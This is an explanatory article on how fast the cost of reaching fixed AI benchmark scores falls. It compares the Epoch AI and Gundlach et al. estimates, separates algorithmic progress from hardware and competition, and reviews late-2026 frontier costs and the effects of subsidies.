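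In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given score. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The price fell 26-fold per year between those two models, and 40-fold per year on the trend Epoch AI fitted to six models. Across all the scores Epoch AI tracked, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

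This method works when models write answers of similar length. Reasoning models don't meet this condition because they can write many times more tokens per question, so the cost of a question can rise while the token price falls.

The cost per task can rise even when token prices fall, as it did with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic charged 75% less for cached input than it had for Fable 5 and kept its other token prices the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs new models through a set of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index, found that the cost per task rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. The new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Without the price cut, a task would have cost about $5.16.

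Token prices can also overstate an increase in the cost per task. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the cost per task rose by only about 60%, because Astra used fewer tokens.

### Epoch AI's price of thought

Epoch AI has since switched to cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise its report *The Plunging Price of Thought* in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The report estimates the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall per year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

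Mathematics got cheaper fastest, at 50% to 52% per quarter, and games slowest, at 39% to 43%. The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score:

| Age of the performance level | Fall per quarter | Fall per year at that rate | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly reached | 66% | 75-fold | 2 months |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| Two years old | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

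Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. Because the price decline slows over time, buyers save the most by waiting just after a breakthrough. Running 10,000 questions through D at $0.90 each costs $9,000. If D has just set an accuracy record, waiting three months should cut the bill to about $3,000, but if a model first reached that accuracy two years ago, the same wait saves only a third.

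Roodman and Bye's most striking example is the falling cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for an estimated $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold per year, far above the average, so the example shows how fast a new level of performance can become cheap but is a poor guide to the typical rate. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact.

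### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Price of Progress* and found a slower fall. They multiplied the token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest prices that Artificial Analysis listed at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. Their benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock AIME problems.

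They removed every model that an earlier one dominated and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · log(a / (1 − a)) + β₂ · t

Here a is accuracy and t is time in years. The equation uses the odds of a right answer, a/(1 − a), because gains become harder to achieve near 100%. In log odds, going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a step as going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ gives the trend in cost at a fixed accuracy. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

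Gundlach and colleagues estimate that costs fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the AIME problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which they summarise as 5- to 10-fold. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.7- to 32-fold is compatible with no fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most accurate model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold per year. The two trends are compatible because they concern different parts of the chart. The frontier moves left at every accuracy models have already reached, and extends up and to the right as developers set new records with larger models and longer reasoning. If the price per token falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as many tokens, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

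Some of the apparent progress in accuracy comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement of frontier models was roughly half as large when cost was held fixed. Starting from 50% accuracy, that means reaching about 66% after a year instead of about 79%. Spending mattered much less on the AIME problems, where most of the improvement remained at fixed cost.

### Separating algorithmic progress

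A price can fall because chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower margins, or a model needs less computation for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues call the last cause algorithmic progress, which they define to include better training data and mixture-of-experts designs.

To estimate it, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Hosts compete to sell the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the open-model trend by the yearly gain from cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the same computing performance costs 30% less each year (a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4). On GPQA Diamond, this gives 4.6/1.4, or about 3.2. They attribute the difference between closed and open models to competition, which reduced the margins of closed models. The last row of this table approximates that effect by dividing the trend for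 all frontier models by the open-model trend:

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all frontier models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open frontier models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The estimate of threefold algorithmic progress is plausible but uncertain, with 90% intervals from about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 8 on the AIME problems. It also depends on counting only models that improved on earlier ones. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the GPQA trend was only 1.2-fold, less than the gain from hardware alone. They suggest that developers also build models for speed and other purposes, so a model can be worthwhile without making GPQA questions cheaper to answer.

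### Reconciling the two estimates

Epoch AI's 13-fold average and Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold range differ less than they appear to. For mathematics alone, Epoch AI reports a 16- to 19-fold fall per year, which is within the 90% interval of 5 to 26 around Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 11.7. The rest of the gap is probably because Epoch AI's data run further into 2026, its benchmarks include games, and it follows each score separately, whereas Gundlach and colleagues fit one trend across all scores.

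A single cost trend depends on how many new and old performance levels it covers. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA results by accuracy, cost fell 31-fold per year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Both studies therefore find that cost falls fastest for recently reached accuracy levels. The halving times that Erol and colleagues report for cost-of-pass also vary widely, corresponding to yearly falls of about 25-fold on MATH-500 and 3-fold on AIME.

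Planners can reasonably assume that the cost of reaching an accuracy that several companies already offer will fall 5- to 13-fold per year. The cost would fall faster for a record set last month and more slowly for a score that cheap models reached years ago.

### The frontier in late 2026

The Intelligence Index shows where the frontier has moved since. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, with nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines the index's cost per task as the average cost in dollars across the evaluations, weighted as in the index. Some parts of the index use ratings other than accuracy, so a one-point gain does not mean that a model passed one more task in a hundred.

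These are some of the results from October and November:

| System | Published | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | November | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | October | 55 | $1.27 |
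| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | October | 35 | $0.98 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts its cost at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. In three weeks, the lowest cost in this table for a score of 57 fell by 85%, while the cost of the highest score rose from $10.04 to $26.54. The table shows both trends that Gundlach and colleagues found up to 2025, but two or three releases are too few to support an annual rate.

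The top of the frontier is now much more expensive than the middle. Fable 5.2 costs about 28 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol and scores eight points higher, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of 44 minutes per task. Token prices don't reflect this gap. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, but it costs more than four times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra.

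GPT-6.2 Astra lies between them, with a score of about 62. Most of the models on the frontier are OpenAI's, and the rest are from Anthropic and Meta. Further down, Meta's Muse Ember scores 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost.

The most expensive systems have kept getting more expensive during 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 cost more than twice as much as its predecessor for a small gain. Fable 5.1 raised the cost by another 20%, and Fable 5.2 doubled it again.

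Comparisons like these only work within one version of the index. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task in the results of 1 September, $7.63 in those of 9 September and $13.04 in version 5, mainly because Artificial Analysis replaced easier tests with longer and harder ones. To follow costs across versions, Artificial Analysis now places models on a separate scale, the Progress Index, which estimates general capability from all its evaluations. It tracks the cost per task of reaching fixed points on that scale.

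### How long a cost ranking lasts

At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, the lowest cost listed for a given accuracy in a six-month-old report is about 3.6 times too high. Rankings can change even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 59 points at $0.58 per task, lost its place on the frontier after three and a half hours to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 61 at $0.55.

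A dated frontier with token counts remains useful because readers can recalculate costs when a provider changes its prices. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose token prices changed after release, so most of the movement came from new models. Adding a new model to the frontier requires running it on the same tasks with the same scaffold. If evaluators publish the tasks, the scaffold and each system's results, others can add new models without retesting the old ones.

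Researchers also use old frontiers to measure trends. Gundlach and colleagues had to recover past prices from the Internet Archive, where many pages failed to load. They could have avoided much of that work if the original benchmark reports had included dated costs.

A buyer's best choice can also change when every price falls by the same factor, even though the frontier keeps the same members. If all the invented systems became ten times cheaper, the break-even error price between B and D would drop from $6.15 to about $0.62. A buyer who loses $1 per error would then be better off switching from B to D. When all prices fall together, more accurate systems become more attractive because the cost of a mistake usually stays the same.

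### List prices and underlying costs

List prices can fall even when answers don't cost less to produce. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, and expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses included.

Subsidies can distort a comparison between two models on one date, but they are less able to explain a long trend, because only a change in the subsidy affects the rate of decline. If OpenAI had sold o3 at cost and Luna at half its cost, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 360-fold. For subsidies alone to make prices fall 13-fold a year for two years, a provider that began by charging its full cost would have to end up charging 0.6% of it. The open-model trend is further evidence of a real decline, since companies that host someone else's model have less reason to sell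 it at a loss for years.

When scarcity inflates the starting price, the fall in price overstates the fall in running cost. If o3 sold for three times what it cost to run and Luna sold at cost, the running cost fell about 240-fold. Prices can also rise with no change in technology. Gundlach and colleagues saw this when cheap hosts stopped offering old models, and they excluded those increases from their analysis.

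Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A developer can train a small model on material that resembles a public test, and the model will then reach the target score cheaply without being as useful as the older model it matches. In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis based 60% of the score on private tests or held-out answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have benefited more from public tests, but the new version also added difficult scientific work, on which they may be weaker. Until someone repeats the price studies on private questions, their figures are best read as measuring the falling cost of benchmark scores.

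Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work falls more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. With the earlier figure of $1 for checking an answer by hand, the fall from $0.30 to $0.0004 reduces the total from $1.30 to just over $1.00, a saving of 23%. Further falls in token prices could save that buyer at most $0.0004 per question, but a system reliable enough to need only half as many checks would save $0.50.
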